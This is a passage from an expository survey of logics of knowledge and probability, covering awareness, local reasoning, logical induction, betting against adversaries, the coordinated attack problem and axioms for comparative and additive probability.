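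Levesque's diagnosis of the agent's failure is less convincing. Someone who explicitly believes p and "if p then q" must still believe "q, or else p and not p". Fagin and colleagues proved that if she also believes that her situations contain no contradictions, she believes q. So she can miss q only if she treats a contradiction as possible. But Ann fails because she hasn't done the division, not because she suspects that 8,051 both is and isn't the product of two primes.

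### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs, and then proposed a simpler idea. They kept ordinary worlds and added an awareness set for each agent at each world, which may contain any formulas whatever. The language gets two new operators:

- A_i φ, "i is aware of φ", is true at a world if φ is in i's awareness set there.
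- X_i φ, "i explicitly believes φ", is true if both A_i φ and K_i φ are true.

K_i φ keeps its old definition but now stands for implicit belief.

A model with one world is enough to show the effect. Ann is outside a museum that is shut on Mondays. In the only world she considers possible, it is Monday and the museum is shut, so she implicitly believes both. Her awareness set contains only "it is Monday" and "if it is Monday, the museum is shut", so she explicitly believes these two formulas but not "the museum is shut". She doesn't explicitly believe their conjunction either, or the tautology "the museum is shut or it isn't", or even "it is Monday and it is Monday".

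The axiom system consists of the usual axioms for K_i and the definition of X_i φ as "A_i φ and K_i φ". It is complete because the awareness sets are arbitrary, so each A_i φ behaves like a new basic proposition. If each agent's relation between worlds is an equivalence relation, the axioms for K_i are those of S5. Testing validity is PSPACE-complete, as it is without awareness.

These axioms reveal little about explicit belief, but the old principles survive in a conditional form:

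- If i explicitly believes φ and "φ implies ψ", and is aware of ψ, then she explicitly believes ψ.
- If φ is valid and i is aware of it, then she explicitly believes φ.

Ann believes "the museum is shut" as soon as it enters her awareness set. For the logic to describe someone who reasons slowly, being aware of a formula must therefore include having worked it out.

Natural restrictions on awareness can bring omniscience back. Suppose that whoever is aware of a formula is also aware of its parts. If Ann explicitly believes "φ implies ψ", she is aware of ψ, so she explicitly believes ψ whenever she explicitly believes φ. Economists usually assume that an agent is aware of exactly the formulas built from certain basic propositions. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes this kind of unawareness as a lack of conception, not of information. That fits someone who has never heard of a disease,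 but it doesn't fit Ann. She is aware of her formula m, and d is built from the same binary digits, so she would also be aware of d and would explicitly believe that the smaller prime ends in 3.

### Several frames of mind

Fagin and Halpern's other proposal explains why people hold contradictory beliefs. A politician may believe in a balanced budget in one frame of mind and in much higher spending in another. In a local-reasoning model, each agent has several sets of worlds at each world, rather than one set. Each set contains the worlds she considers possible in one frame of mind. K_i φ now means that φ is true at every world in at least one of agent i's sets.

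Ann may remember the date when she looks at her diary and the opening hours when she reads her guidebook:

| World | Diary frame | Guidebook frame |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, shut | possible | possible |
| Monday, open | possible | ruled out |
| not Monday, shut | ruled out | possible |
| not Monday, open | ruled out | possible |

She believes from her diary that it is Monday, and from her guidebook that if it is Monday, the museum is shut. She doesn't believe that the museum is shut, because each frame contains a world where it is open. If she combined the two frames, only the world where it is Monday and the museum is shut would remain, and she would believe that it is shut.

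Within a frame she still reasons perfectly. The four principles below all hold for an agent with a single frame, and the two logics reject different ones:

| Principle | Explicit belief with awareness | Frames of mind |
|---|---|---|
| she believes every valid formula | fails | holds |
| if she believes φ, she believes whatever φ alone implies | fails | holds |
| if she believes φ and ψ, she believes "φ and ψ" | fails | fails |
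| if she believes φ and "φ implies ψ", she believes ψ | fails | fails |

Propositional logic and the first two principles, stated as rules of inference, form a complete axiom system for local reasoning. Satisfiability is only NP-complete for any number of agents. Because the agent never has to combine beliefs, it is enough to find, for each φ she believes and each ψ she doesn't, a world where φ is true and ψ is false. A formula gives rise to few such pairs, so every satisfiable formula has a small model. *Complexity results for logics of local reasoning and inconsistent belief* (2005) studied an infinite hierarchy of logics between this one and the standard one, each allowing the agent to combine her beliefs to a different degree.

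The politician can believe φ and also believe ¬φ without believing "φ and ¬φ". If we require every frame to contain at least one world, he can never believe that conjunction. Fagin and colleagues call an agent narrow-minded if in each frame he is sure that it is the only one he has. He then believes that his beliefs are consistent and that he believes everything that follows from them, even when neither is true.

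Local reasoning doesn't help with the 8,051 example. In any frame where Ann believes m, she also believes d, because m alone implies d. The model describes people who fail to combine the separate things they know. Of the two proposals, only awareness covers people who can't do the arithmetic.

### Where the awareness set comes from

An obvious complaint is that the awareness set filters sentences arbitrarily. With a suitable set, an agent can explicitly believe "p is true and I don't explicitly believe p" because this conjunction is in her set and p isn't. In *Reasoning about Resource-Bounded Knowledge*, Pucella (2004) objects that the framework doesn't determine which formulas an agent is aware of. Even if we settled that, he argues, we still couldn't express that she has limited resources for reasoning.

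Fagin and colleagues regard the freedom to choose the awareness set as the strength of the approach, since awareness can mean different things in different applications. They also defend sets that treat equivalent formulas differently. For example, multiplying 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0 from left to right takes more work than it would if the 0 came first, though the product is the same. These are reasons to allow flexibility, but they don't determine which set to choose in a particular case.

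Kurt Konolige's *What Awareness Isn't* (1986) instead proposed a sentential view of belief, in which an agent starts with a stock of sentences and believes whatever she can derive from them with a fixed set of inference rules, which may be incomplete. Halpern, Moses and Vardi's algorithmic knowledge generalizes this. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a formula and her local state (the information she has) and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". She explicitly knows φ if it returns "Yes". For a complete system, Pucella needs only one new axiom, which says that an agent who explicitly knows φ implicitly knows that she does. This holds because the algorithm's output depends only on her own information.

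A program that always answers "Yes" would get "the smaller prime ends in 3" right, but Ann wouldn't know it just because she had that program. A natural requirement is that the algorithm be sound, meaning that it answers "Yes" only when K_i φ is true and "No" only when K_i φ is false. Pucella applied the idea to eavesdroppers on encrypted messages. In a standard model, an eavesdropper can split a message into parts and decrypt a part if he has the key, but can't break the encryption. His algorithm answers "Yes" to "he has message m" exactly when these steps extract m from what he has intercepted.

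In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare awareness, algorithmic knowledge, plain lists of known sentences, and models with impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. They recommend algorithmic knowledge when the modeller knows how the agent computes. But if Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message and doesn't know Eve's method, an awareness set is better because it can contain any sentences. Alice can give some probability to worlds where Eve is aware of the message and the rest to worlds where she isn't.

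A further complaint is that the definition does not explain how awareness grows. The journal version, Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), added time, so that a model can describe agents who acquire and forget knowledge. The modeller can require, for instance, that an agent who becomes aware of a contradiction in her beliefs removes it at the next step, but still has to specify the changes. Lorini and Song (2022) leave the modeller less freedom by computing an agent's awareness from her stock of beliefs, which changes when she learns something new. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, rejects the definition of explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness.

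All four approaches that Halpern and Pucella compared can represent an agent who believes exactly the sentences on any given finite list. In the awareness approach, we let her consider no world possible, so that she implicitly believes everything, and use the list as her awareness set. This construction fails once she has degrees of belief, because a probability distribution needs at least one possible world.

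### Weights for a reasoner with limited time

Awareness does not affect the weights of formulas. Halpern and Pucella put a probability measure on the worlds of an awareness model and found that all the laws of probability still hold. Equivalent formulas therefore have equal weights, even if Ann does not explicitly believe that the weights are equal. This is right if the weights are chances in the world, but wrong if they are Ann's own degrees of belief.

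With impossible worlds, she can have the degrees of belief we expected. We give her four worlds, in which the smaller prime of 8,051 ends in 1, 3, 7 and 9, and put probability 1/4 on each. Three of them are impossible, but she doesn't know which. In general, however, this approach gives up almost everything. An impossible world can make both φ and ¬φ true, or neither, so their weights may add up to more or less than 1. The only law left for the weights alone is that each lies between 0 and 1. (Halpern and Pucella's axiom linking knowledge to weights says that whatever the agent knows has positive weight. In their models it has weight 1, so the axiom needs strengthening for their system to be complete.)

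We also have to decide which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting from a rough description of the situation and removing the worlds that fail a simple test. The test might show that 3 is prime, but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is. As the agent thinks longer, she applies stronger tests and removes more worlds. Exactly one ending is true in each of Ann's four worlds, so her weights for the endings obey the usual laws of probability, and she can be wrong only about arithmetic. After she divides 8,051 by 83, only one world remains.

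In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Gaifman gave up the idea of a single probability function on the whole language. His reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited collection of sentences and must respect only the logical relations she can establish with her own resources. If Ann considers only the four endings, she can give each 1/4. If she adds "83 × 97 = 8,051" to the collection, she can check it, and the probabilities must change although she has observed nothing new. Her degrees of belief therefore depend on which sentences she is considering.

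*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps probabilities for every sentence but weakens the laws they must obey. Its algorithm sets a daily price for each sentence, and a share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. A separate process keeps proving theorems. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader whose trades can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

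This is the betting argument for the laws of probability, but with limits on the bettors' computing time. The prices of φ and ¬φ must still approach a total of one dollar, because a trader could profit forever from any lasting gap. But a trader doesn't count if he would need to factor an enormous number before betting. Suppose we ask each day about a new product of two large primes, and no fast method predicts the primes' last digits. The price of "the smaller prime ends in 3" can then stay near 1/4, as Ann would want.

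Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. If a share paid out only when its sentence was proved, a share in such a sentence and a share in its negation would both be worthless, and their prices would add up to 0. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes how logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every assignment of truth values that is propositionally consistent with what has been proved so far. One share of φ and one of ¬φ are then worth a dollar together in each assignment.

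The algorithm is computable but much too slow to use. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list the criterion's guarantees, including that prices become accurate before proofs are found and that the reasoner comes to trust its own future reasoning. These guarantees concern the long run. A trader who exploits mistaken prices on finitely many days makes only a limited profit, so the criterion permits any price for "the smaller prime factor of 8,051 ends in 3" on the day Ann first asks about it.

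## Which probability an agent should use, and what coordination requires

Agents who know every logical consequence of what they know can still disagree about a probability. Suppose Bob tosses a fair coin, looks at it and covers it with his hand. Before the toss, Ann gave heads probability 1/2. What probability should she give heads now?

After a fair coin has landed but before Ann learns the result, one answer is that her probability of heads is still 1/2, because she has learned nothing about how it landed. The other is that the probability is already either 0 or 1 and Ann doesn't know which. Fagin and Halpern's 1994 logic can express both answers because it leaves the probability assignment to the modeller. In either model, Ann can't tell the heads world from the tails world. If her sample space contains both worlds, K_A(w_A(heads) = 1/2) is true. If it contains only the actual world,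 she knows that w_A(heads) is 0 or 1, but not which.

In 1988, computer scientists analyzing randomized protocols disagreed about which probability to use. Michael Fischer and Lenore Zuck conditioned on everything the agent knows, which gives probability 1/2 that the covered coin is heads. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle, who were studying zero-knowledge proofs (protocols that convince someone of a statement and reveal nothing else), conditioned on the whole present state of the system, including the parts hidden from the agent. On their approach, the probability that the covered coin is heads is 0 or 1, and only future tosses have probability 1/2.

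### Betting against someone who may know more

Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, explained the disagreement with a betting game. Suppose an opponent offers Ann a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads, at a price he chooses. Ann buys at any price up to 50 cents. If the opponent hasn't seen the coin, she doesn't lose on average. But Bob has seen it, so he can offer her a 50-cent ticket only when the coin shows tails, and then she loses 50 cents every time she buys. A bet is safe against an opponent if Ann's average gain is never negative, however his offers depend on what he knows. Buying this ticket at any positive price is not safe against Bob.

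An opponent may also know something in between. Suppose Ann bets that a fair die, which she hasn't seen, shows an even number.

| What the opponent knows | Ann's possible sample spaces | What Ann knows about w_A(even) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all six numbers | it is 1/2 |
| whether the number is above 3 | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | it is 1/3 or 2/3 |
| the number | six spaces with one number each | it is 0 or 1 |

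In the middle row, an opponent who sells 50-cent tickets only when the number is 3 or less makes about 17 cents on each. Ann is safe if she pays no more than 1/3 of a dollar.

Halpern and Tuttle proved that the best assignment depends on the opponent. For a given opponent, Ann's sample space at a world contains the worlds that neither she nor he can rule out there. A ticket on φ at price α is safe exactly when Ann knows that her weight for φ under this assignment is at least α. This is because the opponent must make the same offer at all worlds he can't tell apart. If the weight is at least α in each sample space Ann considers possible, she doesn't lose in any of them. If it is lower in one of them, he can offer the ticket only there.

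Larger sample spaces would make Ann accept bets that lose money. Smaller ones would prevent this but make her refuse some profitable bets. For example, if she used the single-number spaces against the opponent who knows only whether the number is above 3, she would refuse a 30-cent ticket that gains her at least 3 cents on average.

Fischer and Zuck's answer is therefore right against an opponent who knows just what Ann knows, and Halpern, Moses and Tuttle's is right against one who knows the whole present state. But many decisions have no opponent. When someone decides whether to take an umbrella, nobody is adjusting the offers to exploit her. For such decisions it seems right to condition on one's own information, which gives the covered coin probability 1/2.

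### Choices without a probability

Some facts have no probability to begin with. Suppose a machine receives an input bit. If the bit is 0 it tosses a fair coin, and if the bit is 1 it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. If the bit were 1 with probability q, heads would have probability

(1 − q)/2 + 2q/3 = 1/2 + q/6.

But nobody has a distribution for the input, so there is no q and no overall probability of heads.

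Halpern and Tuttle handle this with another adversary, who fixes all the nonprobabilistic choices in advance. A run is one complete history of the system, and a world is now a run together with a time. For each way of fixing the choices, the runs form an ordinary probability space, so the machine has two spaces, one for each input. Before the toss, an agent who hasn't seen the input knows that w(heads) is 1/2 or 2/3, so a 50-cent ticket on heads is safe for her whatever the input was.

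Inventing a value for q would make the calculations easier, but it would change what a guarantee means. Suppose each trial of a randomized test for prime numbers exposes a composite number with probability at least 3/4. The designer can promise that, for each composite number, ten trials all miss it with probability less than one in a million. It doesn't follow that a number is prime with probability 0.999999 if ten trials find nothing, because the number was an input and may have come from someone who submits only composites.

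In Halpern and Pucella's example, keeping the spaces separate prevents Bob from learning anything about which coin Alice picked, even after a hundred heads in a row. If he had started with a prior probability of even one in a million for the double-headed coin, it would have risen to almost 1 by then.

The timing of the adversary's choice also matters. Suppose prisoner a, whose chance of going free is 1/3 before he asks the guard for a name, can buy a 30-cent ticket that pays a dollar if he goes free. If the adversary, a bookie, must fix the guard's habits before the guard speaks, buying after either answer gains the prisoner 1/3 − 0.30 dollars on average, or about 3 cents, whatever the habits are. If the bookie can choose the habits after hearing "b", he chooses a guard who avoids naming b whenever possible, and the prisoner loses his 30 cents.

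*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) analyzes the two games in general. In equilibrium, an agent facing the weaker bookie uses the rule that minimizes his worst-case loss as judged before the observation, while an agent facing the stronger bookie uses the rule that minimizes it as judged afterwards.

### Choosing the moment of the bet

Halpern and Tuttle's remaining adversary chooses when the bet takes place. This matters in asynchronous systems, where an agent may not know the time. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times while Ann, who has no clock, sees nothing. She is offered a bet that the most recent toss landed heads. If the time of the bet was fixed beforehand, the probability is 1/2. But if an opponent watches the tosses and waits for tails before offering the bet, Ann wins only if all ten land heads, which has probability 1/1024. If he waits for heads instead,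 her chance of winning is 1023/1024. Probabilities apply to runs but not to the times within a run, so Ann has only these lower and upper bounds.

Halpern returned to the subject in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, which discusses a puzzle in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell the wakings apart. Suppose she can buy tickets that pay $1 if the coin lands heads. If she buys one ticket per run, the fair price is 50 cents. If she buys one at every waking, the fair price is a third of a dollar, because she pays twice when the coin lands tails. Halpern emphasizes that a model with runs and times can also distinguish versions of the story in which the coin is tossed at different moments, or in which she learns what day it is.

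*Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) avoids the problem by making the current time part of what each agent observes. An agent can then be in a given local state at most once in any run. Her degree of belief in φ is the probability of φ, conditional on the runs that pass through her present state.

### Two generals and common knowledge

When several agents must act together, each needs a view about what the others will do. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formulated in 1978. Two generals are on opposite hills with the enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone is defeated. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without hearing from the other.

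General A sends a messenger to General B proposing that they attack at dawn. A doesn't know whether the message has arrived, so he won't attack yet. If it does arrive, B knows that A is uncertain and sends back a confirmation. B then doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived. A knows this, so he has to confirm the confirmation.

Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ. φ is common knowledge, written Cφ, if Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on are all true. Each messenger who gets through adds one level, but Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that the generals need every level to attack. Under a correct protocol the generals only attack together, so a general who is attacking knows that both are. Hence "they are attacking" implies "everyone knows that they are attacking" at every world. Since the implication holds at every world, everyone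 knows it. So if everyone knows that they are attacking, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and repeating this step gives every further level.

No protocol can achieve this. If the generals attack in some run, they must also attack in the run where the last message to arrive is lost instead. Its sender can't tell the two runs apart, so he still attacks, and the other general must attack too if the protocol is correct. Removing the messages one by one leaves a run in which no message arrived and the generals attack anyway, though they had no prior plan to do so. Halpern's *A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes this to the fact that coordination requires common knowledge, which is sometimes unattainable. If the generals had agreed on a date before they separated, they would already have had common knowledge of it and wouldn't have needed messengers.

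*Common knowledge revisited* points out another obstacle. When a fact becomes common knowledge, each agent has to learn infinitely many new facts. All the agents also have to learn them at the same moment, because if φ is common knowledge then everyone knows that it is. Even a small uncertainty about delivery times can rule this out. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a definition under which agents can acquire common knowledge at different times, and uses it to characterize the equilibria of games in which an attack succeeds only if conditions are favourable and the other player attacks early enough. The characterization doesn't depend on how the players communicate.

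### Common knowledge with a probability

Generals who would accept a 99 per cent chance of success might manage with less than common knowledge. Let E^b φ mean that every agent i in the group knows that w_i(φ) ≥ b. The obvious definition of probabilistic common knowledge is that E^b φ, E^b E^b φ and all further levels are true. Tomović and colleagues attribute this version to the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, and call it the more intuitive one. Fagin and Halpern chose a stronger definition, in which the levels are

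E^b φ, E^b(φ ∧ E^b φ), E^b(φ ∧ E^b(φ ∧ E^b φ)), …

Each level requires belief in the conjunction of φ and the previous level. When the probabilities are countably additive, C^b φ is a fixed point, the weakest statement X equivalent to E^b(φ ∧ X).

For knowledge the two definitions agree, because someone who knows φ and knows ψ also knows "φ and ψ". Someone who gives each of them probability at least b may give their conjunction much less. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the enemy fort is weak, and there are four worlds:

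| World | Fort | Probability | Ann can't tell it from | Bob can't tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weak | 1/5 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | weak | 1/5 | 1, 3 | 4 |
| 3 | strong | 1/5 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4 | strong | 2/5 | none | 2 |

Let b = 1/2 and let φ be "the fort is weak". At world 1, Ann gives φ probability 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/2, so E^b φ is true there. It is also true at world 3, where both have the same information as at world 1, but false at worlds 2 and 4. At world 1, Ann therefore gives E^b φ probability 2/3 and Bob gives it probability 1. The next level and every level after it are true at the same two worlds.

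Yet Ann shouldn't attack at world 1 if Bob attacks exactly when all these levels are true. She thinks that the fort is probably weak and that Bob will probably attack, but she gives probability only 1/3 to both being true, because that happens only at world 1. Fagin and Halpern's second level, E^b(φ ∧ E^b φ), is false there, as it should be. They argued that their definition suits problems like coordinated attack better, and the example supports this for problems where success depends on both a fact and the other agent's action.

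### How good a guarantee the generals can have

Suppose the enemy captures each messenger with probability 1/2, independently of the others. General A tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he sends ten messengers and attacks, and B attacks if at least one of them arrives. If it lands tails, neither attacks. The plan fails only if the coin lands heads and the enemy captures all ten, which has probability 1/2048. In a variant, B also sends a messenger to tell A whether any of A's messengers arrived, but A ignores the reply.

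Halpern and Tuttle compared the guarantees that such protocols give under different probability assignments. The table shows the lowest probability that either general ever gives to "both attack or neither does":

| Probabilities based on | Without the reply | With the reply |
|---|---|---|
| the situation before the coin toss | 2047/2048 | 2047/2048 |
| what the general knows | 1023/1024 | 0 |
| the whole present state | 0 | 0 |

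Without the reply, A gives coordination probability 1023/1024 after heads, and B gives it 1024/1025 if he hears nothing. Both generals always know that their probability of coordination is above 0.99, so E^0.99 of "both attack or neither does" is true at every world. Every further level of E^0.99 is then true as well, which makes the statement probabilistic common knowledge at every world. With the reply, A may learn that B has heard nothing, and he then attacks although he is certain that B won't.

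The bottom row is the strictest. Once the messengers have arrived or failed to arrive, the present state determines whether the attack is coordinated, so the probability is 0 or 1. A protocol that always stays above 0.99 by this standard must never fail, so by the impossibility result it never attacks. The top row is a reasonable guarantee for a designer who has to choose a protocol in advance, but both versions meet it equally well. The middle row matches what the generals would care about when the time comes to attack, and it is the only one that distinguishes the two versions.

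In the version with the reply, General A's belief that B attacks is still high on average. *Probably Approximately Knowing* proves that, if an agent's information determines what she does, her expected degree of belief in a condition when she acts equals the probability that the condition holds when she acts. A attacks with belief 1 if B confirms, 0 if B says he heard nothing, and 1023/1024 if the enemy captures the reply. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1023/1024, which is also the probability that B attacks when A does. It follows that if the condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when an agent acts (here ε is 1/32), then with probability at least 1 − ε she acts with belief 1 − ε or more.

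### When an adversary chooses the losses

When messengers are captured at random, the generals can halve the risk by sending one more. In 1996 George Varghese and Nancy Lynch studied a harder version in which an adversary decides beforehand which messages to lose. Each general starts with a vote for or against attacking and sends a message in each of R rounds. If anyone votes against, nobody may attack. If all vote in favour and every message arrives, all must attack. In every other case they may disagree with probability at most ε. The adversary also chooses the votes but can't see the generals' random choices.

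Varghese and Lynch's algorithm has ε = 1/R. One general secretly draws a number k from 1 to R and includes it in his messages. Each general tracks his information level, which starts at 0. It rises to 1 when he has heard, directly or indirectly, from everyone, and to n + 1 when he learns that everyone else has reached level n. At the end, a general attacks if he knows k, knows that all votes were in favour, and has a level of at least k. Two generals' levels never differ by more than 1, so they can disagree only if k equals the higher level. The adversary doesn't know k, so this happens with probability at most 1/R.

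Varghese and Lynch also proved that no algorithm can do better than 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, raised this lower bound to 1/R, so the algorithm is optimal. They also proved that the levels measure nested knowledge, which Lynch had described informally. If φ describes the votes, a general p is at level n exactly when K_p E^(n−1) φ is true and K_p E^n φ is false.

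Their proof of the bound is a more careful version of the argument that removes messages one at a time. Suppose two generals both vote in favour, and let run j be the run in which every message arrives through round j and none arrives later.

1. In run 0, each general attacks with probability 0, because for all he knows the other voted against.
2. Suppose each attacks with probability at most x in run j. Consider an intermediate run that is the same except that A's message to B in round j + 1 also arrives. A can't tell it from run j, so he attacks with probability at most x.
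3. The two generals disagree with probability at most ε, so in the intermediate run B attacks with probability at most x + ε.
4. B can't tell the intermediate run from run j + 1, so he attacks with probability at most x + ε there too. Exchanging the generals gives the same limit for A.

After R steps, each general attacks with probability at most Rε in run R. Every message arrives in that run, so the generals must attack with probability 1. Therefore ε is at least 1/R.

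The first step depends on the rule that one vote against an attack forbids it. If the rule forbade an attack only when every general voted against it, a general who heard nothing could attack with probability up to ε. The argument would then start from ε instead of 0 and give only the older bound, 1/(R + 1).

The probability of 1/R applies to an observer who knows the votes and which messages were lost, but not the key. But suppose general p ends at exactly level k, so he attacks. By the theorem about levels, he can't rule out that another general has reached only level k − 1 and will stay behind. He can't assign this a probability, because it depends on which messages the adversary chose to lose. Given his own information, he knows only that the probability of agreement is at least 0. This can happen even when every message arrives, if the key is R.

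Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also considered a weaker adversary that must let at least one message through in each round. The chain of runs that connects silence to full communication then has about 3^R links instead of about R, and the lower bound falls to a constant times 3^(−R). The algorithm still works in this model, but it may no longer be the best.

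## How much arithmetic the language should have

In most of these logics, formulas can contain sums of weights and whole-number multiples of them. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo chose this arithmetic in 1988. A modeller could instead choose a poorer language, which only allows comparing one weight with another, or a richer one, which also allows multiplying weights by each other.

| Language | Typical formula | Meaning |
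|---|---|---|
| comparisons | w(rain) ≥ w(snow) | rain is at least as likely as snow |
| sums | w(rain) ≥ w(snow) + w(snow) | rain is at least twice as likely as snow |
| products | w(rain ∧ wind) = w(rain) · w(wind) | rain and wind are independent |

### The case for bare comparisons

John Maynard Keynes, Bruno de Finetti and Bernard Koopman regarded "more likely than" as the basic notion and numerical probability as something we construct from it. Patrick Suppes argued for this view on the practical ground that people can realistically say which of two events is more likely but can't supply a number. Ann may not know whether the probability of rain is 0.6 or 0.65 and still be sure that rain is more likely than snow. Comparisons also seem more stable over time than numerical estimates.

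The drawback is that comparisons carry little information. Suppose "rain" is the only basic proposition. Rain is likelier than no rain whether its weight is 2/3 or 3/5, and no comparison can distinguish the two cases. A sum can, because rain is exactly twice as likely as no rain only if its weight is 2/3. Ibeling and colleagues point out that sums can distinguish any two different probability measures. If the measures disagree about rain, some fraction n/m lies between their two values, and the sum of m copies of w(rain) is more than n under one measure and less than n under the other.

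They also doubt the practical argument. Experiments in the tradition of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman show that people's comparisons of likelihood often break even the simplest laws, such as the law that "A and B" is never more likely than A. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, another example, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are betting on what they think is more likely, adding yellow to both sides has reversed their comparison.

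Some numerical judgments may also be more stable than some comparisons. A person can still believe "rain is more than twice as likely as snow" after a small change of mind, while a change of the same size would make someone give up "rain and snow are equally likely". I think Suppes's argument is a good reason to ask people for rough judgments, but not a reason to keep addition out of the language.

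Bets can even reveal ratios of probabilities. Suppose we know that Ann finds a holiday twice as desirable as a dinner. If she would rather have the dinner when it rains than the holiday when it snows, she thinks rain is more than twice as likely as snow. This method, which goes back to Ramsey, doesn't extend to products of probabilities. On most theories of utility, the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so it is meaningless to say that one outcome's utility is the square of another's.

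A better argument for comparisons is that they require fewer assumptions. A theorist who thinks some pairs of events have no ranking can drop the law that every pair is ranked and keep the rest of the language.

### Why comparisons need infinitely many axioms

De Finetti proposed a natural law for comparisons: if we add to two events a third event that overlaps neither, their ranking stays the same. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's counterexample showed that this law and a few simpler ones don't guarantee that some probability measure fits the ranking. The following example is along the same lines. Five horses run a race that exactly one will win, and we start with these weights, out of a total of 157:

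| Horse | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 20 | 29 | 39 | 60 |

These weights rank every set of horses. In particular:

- d is likelier to win than "a or c" (39 to 38).
- "b or c" is likelier than "a or d" (49 to 48).
- "a or e" is likelier than "c or d" (69 to 68).
- "b or e" is likelier than "a, c or d" (80 to 77).

Suppose Ann reverses the last of these comparisons and keeps the rest of her ranking. No other set of horses has a total between 77 and 80, so her ranking is still a consistent order from least to most likely. De Finetti's law also holds, because the two sets she swapped have no horse in common and together include every horse, so no horse can be added to both.

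But no probabilities fit her ranking. Together, the four events she ranks as more likely contain a, c and d twice each and b and e once each, and so do the four she ranks as less likely. If probabilities did fit, adding up the four comparisons would make a number greater than itself.

The missing law is a counting condition like the one Heifetz and Mongin used for type spaces. If the same number of events on each of two lists occur in every possible outcome, then the events on one list can't all be likelier than their counterparts on the other. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that a version of this law that also covers ties is enough. The law is an infinite family of axioms, one for each length of list.

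Ibeling and colleagues proved that no finite list of axioms can replace this family. The n events mentioned in an axiom divide the possibilities into at most 2^n groups, so the axiom can rule out a faulty ranking only if the fault remains after we merge the possibilities into 2^n groups or fewer. For every m ≥ 6, Peter Fishburn had constructed a ranking over m possibilities that no probability measure fits, but whose refutation needs at least m − 1 different comparisons. A faulty ranking of k possibilities always has a refutation with at most k + 1 comparisons, so if we merge the possibilities in Fishburn's ranking into m − 3 groups or fewer, some measure fits the result. For any finite list of axioms, we can therefore choose m large enough that Fishburn's ranking satisfies them all, although no probability measure fits it.

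John Burgess proposed a rule of inference, called polarization, that can do what the axioms can't. It is based on work by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. If we can prove φ by assuming that some new proposition, which φ doesn't mention, divides an event into two equally likely halves, then we may infer φ without the assumption. The rule is sound because we can always imagine a fair coin that has nothing to do with the subject.

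We can refute Ann's ranking with two such coins. They have four equally likely outcomes, and we can put one of her four comparisons inside each. Events inside different outcomes can't occur together, so de Finetti's law now lets us combine the four comparisons into one. In the combined comparison, one event is likelier than another, though both consist of two quarters each of a, c and d and one quarter each of b and e. Ibeling and colleagues proved that polarization, de Finetti's law and a few basic principles form a complete system.

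### Sums

If the language has addition, a finite list of axioms is enough without any special rule. Ibeling and colleagues' system has the additivity axiom, the usual laws of addition, some basic principles about order, and two laws for cancelling terms:

- If a + e ≥ c + f and b + f ≥ d + e, then a + b ≥ c + d.
- If a + b ≥ c + d and d ≥ b, then a ≥ c.

Their completeness proof removes the unknown weights one at a time. For example, a + x > b and c > x + d together give a + c > b + d, which does not contain x. If the formula has no model, this process ends in the contradiction 0 > 0.

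Testing satisfiability is NP-complete with or without sums. Sums don't require a mysterious scale of numbers either, because every satisfiable formula with sums has a model in which all the probabilities are fractions. In such a model, we can divide the worlds finely enough that "at least as likely" means "true in at least as many worlds". For a logic in which every pair of events is comparable, I can't see what a modeller gains by leaving addition out.

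### Two comparisons that force 1/√2

The conditional probability w(rain | wind) is w(rain ∧ wind)/w(wind), and we can express some statements about it using only sums. To say that rain has probability at least 2/3 given wind, we write 3w(rain ∧ wind) ≥ 2w(wind). To compare two conditional probabilities with the same condition, as in "given wind, rain is at least as likely as snow", we can cancel the denominators and write w(rain ∧ wind) ≥ w(snow ∧ wind).

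This stops working when the conditions differ. "Rain is at least as likely given wind as given no wind" becomes

w(rain ∧ wind) · w(¬wind) ≥ w(rain ∧ ¬wind) · w(wind),

which contains products of unknown weights. The statement is a very ordinary one, since it says that wind is no evidence against rain.

Comparisons of this kind are much more powerful than they look. Consider two statements, neither of which mentions a number:

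1. "Rain and wind" is exactly as likely as its negation.
2. Rain given wind is exactly as likely as wind.

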